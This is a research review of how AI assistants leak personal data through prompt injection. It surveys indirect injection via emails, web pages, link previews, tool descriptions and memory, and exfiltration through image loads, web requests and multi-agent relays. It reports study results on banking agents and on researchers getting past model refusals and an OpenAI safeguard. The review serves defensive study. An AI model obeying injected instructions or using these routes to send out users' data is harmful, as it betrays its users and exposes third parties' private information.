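# Leakage of personal and sensitive data from AI assistants through prompt injection: the research evidence

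## What does it mean for an AI assistant to leak personal data through injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or its operator, the company that runs the software. If the software holds private information or can reach it, a successful injection can pass that information to the attacker. Security researchers use the term "exfiltration" for the transfer of data to someone not entitled to it. AI assistants, which answer a user and may read the user's files, messages or web pages, are the most exposed of these products.

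### How an assistant puts together what it reads

At any given moment, a language model works from a single body of text called its context. *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to such systems, lists the usual components of the context: the user's input, the operator's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), memory, and feedback from the environment. Memory here means information that an assistant stores about a user and brings into later conversations. The feedback consists largely of retrieved documents and tool results. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that sends an email or opens a web page. An agent is an assistant that takes actions in several steps by calling tools.

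When a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's email, the software places the request in the model's context, after the operator's instructions and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a call to the mail tool. The software runs the call and adds the text of the emails to the context, which now includes text written by everyone who emailed the user that morning. The model then predicts what should come next, which may be a summary or a call to another tool.

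*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes all of a model's input as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes, in which the model cannot dependably weigh an instruction by its origin. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) makes a more technical version of the argument. It compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack on websites in which an outsider types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can fully prevent that attack with a "parameterised query", which keeps the command and the visitor's text apart so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it handles operator instructions and a stranger's email by the same operation, predicting the next token.

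Developers try to make models separate instructions from data. They train models to give instructions priority over anything in the data that resembles an instruction, mark which passages are data, and run detectors over incoming text. David C regards all of these as overlays on a technology that does not make the distinction itself, and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixable in the way that SQL injection, its database counterpart, is. This judgement concerns current language models and does not rule out defences that restrict what the surrounding software can do.

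### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. In the early cases, from 2022, people using an application built on a language model typed text that diverted it from its purpose or made it reveal the operator's hidden instructions. The user's own privacy was seldom at stake, since the attacker and the user were the same person. Many people use "prompt injection" for any attempt to get a model to produce forbidden content. Willison calls that jailbreaking and reserves "injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context. The distinction matters because a developer who thinks injection only means an embarrassing answer is likely to ignore it.

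Indirect prompt injection reaches the model through material the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*, and noted that researchers had until then assumed that attackers were the model's own users. Once an assistant retrieves outside text, an attacker with no access to the assistant can reach another person's session by leaving instructions where the assistant is likely to find them. The attacker may put them on a public page and wait for a search to bring them up, email them to a chosen person, or trick a user into copying and pasting them.

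To test the idea, Greshake and colleagues built a small assistant on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. They gave it mock tools for searching, reading the page a user had open, fetching web addresses, reading and sending email, looking through an address book, and saving notes to memory. In one demonstration, hidden instructions in an incoming email caused the assistant to read the address book and forward those instructions to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then read them. In another, the assistant saved part of the injected text to its memory. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. The instructions then took effect again.

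They also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat. Its filters blocked some text when a user typed it but let the same text through when the assistant read it from a page. In most cases, the injected instructions kept controlling the conversation until the session ended. The test assistant worked on prepared content and could not contact any real system, and the models are now several generations old. The demonstrations showed that such attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed today.

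### Three conditions for theft

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's email, which includes an appointment reminder from a clinic, a bank statement, a note from a colleague and a message from a stranger. The stranger's message tells the assistant to gather certain details from the other emails and send them to an outside address. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim only has to use the assistant as usual. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, allowed this type of attack. Criminals have begun to write such emails. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages designed to manipulate both the human reader and an AI assistant.

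Willison argues that this kind of data theft becomes possible when a system can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The inbox assistant meets all three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents the theft.

In the first case, the assistant has no access to private data. The user pastes the stranger's email into an assistant with no connection to the mailbox, no stored memory and no files, and asks what the email is about. The hidden passage may still influence the model, but the model has no bank statement or clinic reminder to collect.

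Removing the untrusted text means the assistant reads only what the user wrote, such as a folder of personal notes, so a stranger cannot put instructions into its context. For email, this text is hard to remove without making the assistant useless, because its task is to read what other people have sent. Limiting the assistant to known contacts helps less than it seems to, because a colleague may forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account.

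The last possibility is to block every channel through which data could leave. The assistant reads the whole inbox, including the hostile message, but can only show a plain-text summary on the user's own screen. Even if the model gathers the bank details, it cannot send them to the attacker. Removing the "send email" function is not enough to achieve this. Willison points out that any web request can carry stolen information, including one that loads an image, and so can a link that the user later clicks. Even with every channel blocked, the user could still be harmed in other ways. For example, Greshake and colleagues showed that injected text could make an assistant misreport the material it was summarising.

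The three conditions describe when theft is possible. Whether it happens also depends on the model, which may not act on the hidden passage and does not behave the same way every time. The conditions are still a useful check because a person can apply them to an assistant without knowing anything about the model inside it. They also show how parts that are harmless separately can create a risk together. For example, a user might connect a mail reader from one supplier to a web tool from another and so meet all three conditions, even though neither supplier's product does so alone. According to Willison, vendors usually fixed the flaws that researchers reported by closing the outgoing channel, which does not help users who combine tools themselves.

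### Personal data, special categories and secrets

The data the stranger obtains from the inbox may fall into several legal classes. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Someone is identifiable if others can single them out directly or indirectly, for example by a name, an identification number, location data or an online identifier. The European Commission's page *Definitions of "personal data" and "processing"* adds that separate pieces of information count if together they can identify a particular person, and that encrypted or pseudonymised data remain personal as long as someone can use them to re-identify that person. Almost everything in an inbox therefore qualifies, and much of it concerns people other than the user. The colleague who wrote the note,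 for example, has data at risk without having chosen to use the assistant.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing this definition as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, data would not necessarily be personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had agreed to keep the existing wording. Negotiations with the European Parliament had not yet begun.

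Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to what it calls special categories. As the Irish regulator sets them out in the Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data*, they are:

- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership
- genetic data, and biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely
- data concerning health
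- data concerning sex life or sexual orientation

The law prohibits processing special categories of personal data except in limited circumstances, such as with explicit consent. One such category is health data, which includes information about a person's health care that reveals their state of health, so a clinic's appointment reminder can qualify even if it names no illness.

The list omits bank details and passwords, although many people would consider them the worst things to lose. The wider term "sensitive data" covers any data whose disclosure does particular harm, including the legally protected categories, financial details, passwords and private messages. Some sensitive data are not personal data. The password to someone's email account relates to that person, but an access key for a company's server may relate to nobody in particular, even though its theft can expose the records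 of every customer on the server. A study that reports leaked "secrets" may therefore be describing a leak of personal data, or the loss of something that would make such a leak possible.

### Other ways in which data escape

Newspapers and product notices often use "leak" for any unwanted disclosure involving AI. Four other kinds of disclosure produce similar results to injection but have different causes, so they need different remedies.

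| Kind of leak | Where the data are | What causes the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | In the context, or within reach of the assistant's tools | An attacker's text, read during use |
| Recall of training data | In the model's learned parameters | Memorisation during training, sometimes brought out by a crafted question |
| Accidental oversharing | In the context, or within reach of the assistant's tools | The assistant's own error, with no attacker |
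| Backdoor | In the context, or within reach of the assistant's tools | Hidden behaviour that an attacker trained into the model |
| Server breach | On the provider's computers | Intrusion into ordinary infrastructure |

A model may memorise personal data during training and later reproduce it, such as a phone number that appeared on a web page. Memorisation cannot reveal an email that arrived this morning, because the email was not in the training data. Gan and colleagues classify indirect injection as a problem with a system's inputs and memorisation as a flaw of the model.

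Accidental oversharing is closer to injection, because the data may come from the same inbox and leave through the same tool. An assistant drafting a message to an employer might mention a medical appointment that the user would have left out. Unlike in an injection, no outsider has interfered, so a filter for hostile instructions would find none.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the model before the user installs it, so defending against one starts with checking where the model came from. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained models to retrieve a user's stored information and transmit it when certain ordinary words appeared in a question. They contrast this with injection, which works on a model that hasn't been tampered with.

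A server breach need not involve the model's behaviour, so it can expose users' prompts even if the assistant resists every injection. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes a study published by the security firm Dragos, in which HD Moore and his team sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique fake secret, such as a password or an access key, so that any later use of it would reveal which service had lost it. Moore concluded that three providers had suffered breaches without knowing it. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises the same study as evidence that providers had been compromised and that marketplaces selling the use of models had accessed customers' prompts without authorisation.

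### Attack success rate and utility

Researchers who test assistants for prompt injection generally report two measures. The attack success rate is the fraction of injection attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Utility is the fraction of the user's own tasks that the assistant completes correctly.

In a hypothetical test, an assistant receives 100 hostile emails and 80 ordinary requests. Five of the emails get it to send the bank details to the outside address, so the attack success rate is 5%. It completes 72 of the 80 requests correctly, so its utility is 90%. The developers then add a defence that lowers the attack success rate to 1%. Utility also falls, to 75%, because the assistant sometimes mistakes a legitimate email for an attack and now completes only 60 requests. Both figures are needed to judge a defence, since an assistant that refused every request would have an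 attack success rate of zero and a utility of zero.

The first fraction depends heavily on the stated goal. Suppose the assistant began to follow the stranger's instructions in 20 of the original 100 attempts, but failed to send anything in 15 of those. A researcher who counted every attempt in which the assistant began to follow the instructions would report 20%, while one who counted only those in which it sent data would report 5%. Results also depend on the threat model, meaning the study's assumptions about what the attacker knows, controls and wants. An attacker who knows which assistant the victim uses and can rehearse against a copy is more dangerous than one who writes a single email without that knowledge or practice.

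A low success rate per attempt can also mean a high risk to one person, because emails cost almost nothing to send. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 emails has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent, since an assistant that ignores one message will probably ignore a near copy, though an attacker who varies the wording may do better. The calculation still helps explain why Willison is unimpressed by products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web application security.

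## How does the data travel from the assistant to the attacker?

In the inbox example, a stranger's email and a bank statement sit in the same context, and a moment later the stranger has the bank details. The transfer has four stages. The attacker's text enters the context, the model takes it for an instruction, the assistant gathers the data, and the data leaves for a place where the attacker can read it. A leak has to get through all four, so its probability is a product:

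P(leak) = P(entry) × P(acceptance, given entry) × P(gathering, given acceptance) × P(exit, given gathering)

Suppose half of all hostile emails reach the model's context, and the model accepts the instruction in 40% of those cases. Suppose it finds the data in 90% of the cases where it accepts, and sends the data out in half of the cases where it finds it. The chance that a hostile email causes a leak is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 9%, well below the 40% for acceptance alone.

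*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides the process more finely, into seven stages borrowed from the study of malicious software. It separates injection from the defeat of a model's safety training, and adds stages for persisting in memory and spreading to other systems. The researchers applied the scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They found that at least 21 passed through four or more stages, while those from 2023 passed through two or three. Because they chose prominent cases, the trend shows that longer attacks have become possible, but not how common they are.

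### How the attacker's text gets in

To start a leak, the attacker needs to write somewhere the assistant will later read. Besides emails and web pages, researchers have used shared documents, a block of code that the victim pastes into a chat, the description of an add-on tool, and a text field in a company database. Brodt and colleagues add images and audio recordings, since many models now process both.

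Many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any link that comes up in a conversation, including the page's title and a short description written for machines. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack through these previews "implicit" injection, because the user neither asked for the attacker's text nor saw it. The attacker doesn't have to own the website, since controlling an advertisement or a user comment on the page can be enough.

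The attacker's text can also enter long before the leak. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two cases. In one, the text lies dormant in an email or document and returns to the context only when a later question retrieves it. In the other, the assistant has saved the text to its memory. Saved text can influence every later conversation, whatever the user asks about.

### Why the model takes the text for an instruction

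Developers tag each part of a model's context with its source, such as the user or a tool, to help the model separate instructions from data. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models track these tags internally. They placed identical passages of ordinary web text inside each of five tags: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only from the tags' effect on that activity.

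The researchers then took messages that real users had written and labelled them as tool output, so that style and tag disagreed, as in an indirect injection. In four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes still assigned the messages a 76–88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. These models therefore represent text that sounds like a user much as if it came from the user, whatever its tag. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

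To connect the measurement to data theft, the researchers wrote 212 different framings around one fixed request to send out a file. They hid these in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and ran 1,000 attempts. They then grouped the attempts by how strongly the request registered as user text. The agent sent the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. The request never changed, so its content cannot explain the difference. The framings might still influence the agent in some other way, although the relationship held when the researchers controlled for the source each framing claimed.

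A separate experiment on harmful chat requests gives better evidence of cause. Ye and colleagues added forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning, and the attacks succeeded 61% of the time. When another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style, success fell to 10%. The same kind of forgery also worked on agents with access to a local file of secrets. With ordinary injections, the agents uploaded the file in 0–2% of attempts, except for one model at 26%. Forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70%. The agents sent the file to a remote server, so these tests cover the whole path, though in a test environment.

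Ye and colleagues conclude that when models resist injection, they do so mainly by recognising familiar attacks, not by identifying where text came from. If so, a good score against known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones. However, the team applied the probes only to the four open models, and it is not yet known whether larger commercial models represent sources in the same way.

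False information in an email could deceive even a model that never obeyed instructions there. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility. When a mail tool returns a message, the mail service supplies some fields, such as the sender's address, and the sender writes others, such as the body. The assistant relies on the service's fields to decide whom to trust. An attacker can write a body that imitates the layout of the tool's output, so the model treats part of the body as a separate message from, say, the user's manager.

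The difference from ordinary injection can be put in symbols. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. Each attack makes the model respond nearly as if A had arrived somewhere else:

- Instruction injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)
- Data injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

In a data injection attack, the assistant continues the user's task but relies on false information the attacker planted. Detectors that look for commands miss the attack, as do monitors that check whether the assistant has strayed from its task.

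Choi and colleagues first gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 157 test cases and counted how often a model returned the attacker's value instead of the true one. Attack success rates were 31–43% on structured records such as emails and calendar entries, and 33–100% on descriptions of web pages. They then tested an agent running on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with email, banking and other services. With no added defence, 0.2% of 935 instruction injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections. Across the added defences, instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and data injections up to 50.0%.

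An agent can be almost immune to injected commands and still act on injected data about half the time. The attacker must know the layout the assistant uses, but can often learn it by running a copy of the assistant. The demonstrations on commercial products mostly involved unwanted actions, such as clicking the wrong button or running an attacker's code. A forged sender could plausibly also lead an assistant to send a confidential document to the wrong person, but Choi and colleagues did not report a separate rate for leaks.

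### Where the assistant finds the data

Once the model has accepted the attacker's text, the data must either be in the context already or be within reach of a tool. Researchers have taken data from the following places:

- the current conversation, including the user's requests and anything pasted into them
- the assistant's memory of earlier conversations
- mailboxes and files that the user has connected
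- databases, which often hold records about people who have never used the assistant

An assistant normally works with its user's access rights, so an attacker can use it to open files that the attacker has no right to open. Lan and colleagues compare this to the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which a program with legitimate authority misuses it for someone who has none. If the assistant doesn't have the data, an injected instruction may lead it to ask the user.

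Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, pointed out that a model can infer data the user never stated, such as an age range from a remark about finishing school or planning to retire. Memory increases the risk because an attacker can collect data after the conversation in which it appeared. The attacker can use one injection to tell the assistant to save certain details whenever they come up, and another, weeks later, to collect them.

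*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) examined how much commercial assistants store. In June and July 2026, the researchers ran about 3,800 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, posing as two invented people with unusual personal details, so that any detail an assistant later revealed could only have come from that account. The assistants stored health information and other sensitive data, and the memory visible to users showed about 20% less than the assistants held. All five still revealed some details after the researchers deleted everything. A user who checks or clears the visible memory may therefore underestimate what an injection could reach.

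Assistants also stored more when the invented users pasted in documents containing phrases that prompt an assistant to remember things. Compared with ordinary conversation, storage rose by 25% for Copilot, 15% for Claude and 10% for Gemini. In a proof of concept that gave Gemini access to email, Jarin and colleagues measured a leakage rate of 31.9% from memory to outside recipients, including highly sensitive details. The details were synthetic, and the researchers tested email leakage only on Gemini, so the result is weak evidence about other assistants.

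### How the data gets out

The data must finally reach something that the attacker can read. There are five main ways for it to do so.

| Way out | How the attacker receives the data |
|---|---|
| A message | The assistant sends an email or chat message to an account the attacker reads. |
| A web request | The assistant opens a web address that contains the data, and the attacker's server records it. |
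| An automatically loaded image | The application displays a reply with an image in it, and its request for the image carries the data. |
| A tool's input | The assistant passes the data to a tool that the attacker built. |
| Another agent | The assistant hands the data to a second agent, which has one of the other ways out. |

The assistant can also send data to the attacker by filling in a web form instead of sending a message. The image route works without the assistant deciding to contact anyone, because the application fetches the picture when it shows the reply. Researchers had used this route against ChatGPT by 2023, and Schwartzman judged in 2024 that OpenAI had only partly blocked it.

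The user may see no sign that data has left. Lan and colleagues built an agent on a small version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from 2024, and asked it to summarise web pages whose previews contained hostile text. In 480 runs, the agent sent planted test data to the researchers' server about 89% of the time. Checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks because the answer was an ordinary summary. A variant of the attack also got past simple filters on outgoing traffic.

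These runs covered the whole path, but under conditions that favoured the attacker. The sensitive data was already in the context, the operator's instructions dealt only with the format for using tools, and nothing cleaned the incoming text. The 89% was therefore measured on an undefended small model, not a current product. The finding about invisibility should hold more widely, because the request appears in a record of network traffic but not in the conversation.

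### Web requests from ChatGPT

Schwartzman's June 2024 paper is an early demonstration of the web-request route in a widely used product. It covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the models then behind ChatGPT, so its findings are now historical. The victim had to paste in a long piece of code containing hidden instructions. ChatGPT then followed them and disclosed the user's age range, or in a second version a full postal code, through the web addresses it opened. Schwartzman bypassed an OpenAI safeguard against sending data this way.

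Schwartzman showed the full path from pasted text to the receiving server, but did not give a success rate or state whether the personal details were invented. ChatGPT would open no more than ten addresses per prompt, which limited the attack to ten characters at a time, and the delay might have alerted the user. When Schwartzman reported the problem through OpenAI's disclosure programme, OpenAI replied that it was "non applicable". MITRE, which helps run the public catalogue of software flaws, declined to list it because ChatGPT is a web service and not software that customers control.

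Two years later, *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) found that a similar route still existed. In the study's scenario, the victim finds a harmless-looking blog post through a search engine and asks ChatGPT to summarise it. The page contains text that the browser hides from the reader but ChatGPT processes. ChatGPT's memory holds the private information.

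The researchers ran two experiments. The first measured only whether the model accepted the injected text. On ChatGPT 5.3, a new technique succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts (72%), compared with 4 of 136 (3%) for an older one. The second attempted the whole leak on ChatGPT 5.2, using a fictitious birthday. Even when the injection succeeds, the model tends to refuse requests to send out personal information, so the researchers added a step that overcame this refusal. On 3 February 2026, their server recorded three requests from ChatGPT's browsing tool within five seconds, and the last one contained the birthday.

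The log entry proves that the full path worked in a deployed chatbot, but Yang and colleagues report no success rate for the complete leak. The 72% is the success rate of one step, measured on a different version of the model. The researchers also assumed that the attacker could predict the user's request, tested only in Korean, and noticed that small changes in tone affected the result.

### Tools built by the attacker

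Assistants can use add-on tools that anyone may publish. A tool's code normally cannot see the conversation, only the input the assistant sends it, such as a city name for a weather service. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a tool's name and description could cause an assistant to send it much more.

This attack works only if the user installs the tool, the assistant chooses it for a task and includes the private context in the input, and the tool's code forwards that input to the attacker. Jia and colleagues tested whether the assistant would choose the tool and include the private context. They left the forwarding to techniques from earlier work and did not send data to an attacker, so the study shows only part of the path. Forwarding is probably the easiest part for a real attacker because it is ordinary programming.

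The researchers trained a language model to write tool descriptions, rewarding it when a test assistant chose the tool and copied the context into it. They trained it on 800 simulated users and tested the results on 200 others, whose requests covered areas such as health, finance and travel. All the conversations were synthetic. To measure how much the assistant disclosed, they compared the tool's input A with the true context C:

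similarity = 1 − (number of word-level edits needed to turn A into C) ÷ (length of the longer text)

With Qwen-3-8B, the small model used in training, the assistant chose the malicious tool for 92% of users when the target was the user's request and 89% when it was the conversation history. In those cases, the average similarity score, where 1 means an exact copy, was 0.99 for requests and 0.85 for histories. The descriptions also worked on models not used in training. GPT-5.1, for example, chose the tool for 71% of users when the target was the request and 67% when it was the history.

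The rate was lower in a real product. Claude Code, a programming assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the malicious tool from a set of 20 tools in 22 of 100 cases, with a similarity of 0.77 when it did. That rate is still substantial for a tool that would remain installed and could be chosen repeatedly. The assistant usually called the malicious tool first and called no other, so the context did not contain emails or files from other tools for the attack to collect.

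### Agents with separate access rights

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. A central agent, the orchestrator, passes parts of the user's request to specialised agents, each with its own tools. This looks safer because no single agent can both read the database and send email. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single injection could get data across that division.

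The test system had an orchestrator, a database agent and an email agent. Its database held one table open to all staff and one private table with employees' social security numbers. Only privileged users could reach the private table, and the database agent could not detect it when acting for anyone else. An attacker without privileged access therefore could not get the social security numbers by querying the system directly.

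The attacker instead placed text in the open table. When a privileged user asked a harmless question, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent read the attacker's text along with the answer. The agent now had the privileged user's rights, which let it fetch the social security numbers and pass them to the orchestrator with a request to send them on. The orchestrator gave the job to the email agent. The access controls worked as designed, because the privileged user's session was allowed to read the social security numbers.

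Naik and colleagues ran this attack 3,000 times on each of five models from 2025. They counted a run as a success only if the correct numbers went to the attacker's address. Their main measure is the expected number of user questions per successful theft, which is the number of runs divided by successes, rounded up. The ranges below cover databases of three sizes.

| Model | Questions per theft, attacker knows the database layout | Questions per theft, attacker does not |
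|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest database, no thefts in the others | No thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts |

Keeping the layout secret helped somewhat but did not stop the attack on any of the three weaker models. The experiment covers the path from the poisoned record to the outgoing email. Naik and colleagues assumed that an attacker could plant the record, suggesting that a junior employee might have permission to edit the open table or that a customer's complaint might be filed there automatically.

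They argue that even one success in 500 questions is dangerous, because a company of 100 people could suffer a leak within five days. That estimate holds only if each person asks one question per day, and every question comes from a privileged user and brings up the poisoned record. If fewer questions meet those conditions, a leak would take longer, although a handful would be enough for GPT-4.1 mini.

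The rate of theft also depended on which model filled each role. When Claude Sonnet 4 served as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the agents below it, attacks stole data about once in every 6 to 16 questions, even though no attack had succeeded when Claude Sonnet 4 filled every role. The weaker database agent had rephrased the attacker's text, so the orchestrator received what looked like a routine request from another agent.

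## What did the experiments on a banking assistant find?

When a customer asks an AI agent to pay a bill or check a statement, the agent can see personal details such as a balance or a home address. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) used a fictitious bank and customers to test how often hidden instructions could make a banking agent disclose such details. Many earlier tests had focused on harmful actions, such as sending money to the attacker. When they did involve data, it usually arrived through a channel the attacker controlled, like a security code in an incoming email.

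### The test environment

The study extended *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated environment with four settings: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has its own tools and invented data, a list of tasks a user might request, and a list of goals an attacker might have. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases in the original version. The bank has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, which makes 144 cases. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account.

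In each case, AgentDojo puts the attacker's text into a tool result that the agent must read to do the user's task, so entry, the first of the four stages of a leak (entry, acceptance, gathering and exit), is close to certain. After the run, ordinary code checks the agent's answer and the state of the accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker reached the goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because text that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

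Besides the attack success rate, AgentDojo reports two measures of utility. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful on the attacker's behalf. An agent that pays the bill correctly but also leaks the customer's address fails on utility under attack.

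In the original AgentDojo tests, attacks on GPT-4o reached their goal in 47.7% of cases. They rarely worked when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. They never worked when the goal required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information, although the agent often did one of the two. Alizadeh and colleagues added a systematic comparison of requests for different kinds of personal data, which AgentDojo lacked.

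### Four requests for a customer's details

The researchers wrote four attacker goals, each a request to email details to an outside address:

- the account balance and the customer's address
- the account balance and the password
- the account balance, the password and the address
- the password alone

The researchers had planned a single request, but in early trials the models became noticeably more cautious when the request mentioned a password, so they used four. Combining these with the 16 user tasks gave 64 cases per model. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 (70B) and Llama 4 (17B). All but Llama 4 came out before 2025, so the results describe agents that are now several generations old.

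In the study's threat model, the attacker can insert text into the data the agent reads but cannot change the operator's instructions. The customer is honest and has not pasted anything from an untrusted source. The attacker also has full access to, or knowledge of, the system that retrieves the data. Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this is not typical of production systems. The hostile text addressed the customer and the model by name.

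These assumptions help the attacker, but the attack was a general template that nobody had tuned to a particular model, and tuning can greatly increase an attack's success rate. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's office setting and found that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks developed for that model succeeded 81% (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, 2025). The banking results may therefore overstate the danger from a stranger who knows little about the system and understate the danger from a skilled attacker who has studied the model.

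### How often the agents disclosed something

The attack success rate, averaged over the four requests, was around 20% for most models and 40% for Llama 4, but it differed greatly between requests. When the attacker asked for the balance and address, Claude 3.5 Sonnet disclosed at least one of them in 93% of cases and Llama 4 in 55%. When the attacker asked for the password alone, the success rate was zero for every model except Llama 4.

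A real attacker would choose the request most likely to work, so the average success rate understates the risk that a targeted customer's balance and address will be stolen. CAISI similarly argues for reporting results separately for each attacker goal, because attackers achieve some goals far more often than others and some goals cause far more damage.

Most models also became worse at the customer's own tasks under attack, with utility falling by 15 to 50 percentage points, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly better. GPT-4o, one of the most resilient, fell from 87.5% to 79.7% in the researchers' figures for their defence tests. This 7.8-point drop equals its attack success rate in the same tests. The agent may have completed the customer's tasks about as often as before, with the lower score reflecting only the cases where it also leaked data.

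For other models, the fall in utility was too large to explain in this way. Some of it may come from AgentDojo itself, which sometimes overwrites information the agent needs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a critique of such benchmarks, gives the example of the bill-paying task, where the attacker's text replaced the contents of the bill, so even an agent that ignored the attack could not have known what to pay. The fall in utility is therefore an unreliable measure of how much the attack distracted the agent.

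### What counted as a leak

An attack could count as successful without a message reaching the attacker's inbox, even though the four requests used the word "email". In the simplified code that Alizadeh and colleagues published for a later version of the test, an item counted as leaked if its value appeared in either the agent's output or the log of the relevant tool. The whole attack counted as a success if one item leaked, even if the attacker had asked for three.

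In one of the study's sample responses, the agent replies with the customer's balance and city. In another, it gives the balance but refuses to give the password. The attacker receives nothing if such a reply appears only on the customer's own screen.

It is also unclear whether the agent could send email. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lists functions from AgentDojo's banking setting for reading account details and files and for making or scheduling payments. The standard tasks also require the agent to change a password and update an address. Together, these functions would account for all 11 standard tools and leave none for email, although the researchers may have added an email tool for their own tests.

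The success rates are therefore best read as measuring how often the agent followed the attacker's instruction and disclosed at least some of the data. They do not establish that the data reached the attacker, so they cannot be compared with the rates in OMNI-LEAK, which counted only data sent to the attacker's address.

Alizadeh and colleagues describe the attack's target as data the agent has already observed while working for the customer. In the published code's reference solution, however, the agent calls a function for each item the attacker wants, so in some cases it may have fetched the balance or address only because the attacker asked for it. A customer would be harmed either way, but the remedy differs. Restricting the agent's tools can prevent it from fetching extra data but cannot remove data already in its context.

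### Passwords and other closely guarded data

An attack counted as a success if it leaked a single item, so the researchers also counted password leaks separately. When the attacker asked for the password and the balance, GPT-3.5 Turbo disclosed the password in 18.75% of cases and Llama 4 in 12.5%. The other four models did not disclose it, even when they disclosed the balance. When the attacker also asked for the address, every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo leaked the password at least once. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that a password is more likely to leak when the attacker asks for it along with other details.

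Each of these percentages rests on only 16 cases, one for each user task. A rate of 18.75% is 3 cases out of 16. To see how much such a figure could vary by chance, one can calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson method suits small samples. For an observed rate p in n cases, with z = 1.96, the interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

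| Result | Cases | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model with no password leaks | 0 of 16 | 0% | 0–19% |
| Llama 4, password requested with balance | 2 of 16 | 12.5% | 3–36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, password requested with balance | 3 of 16 | 18.75% | 7–43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no password requested | 15 of 16 | about 93% | 72–99% |

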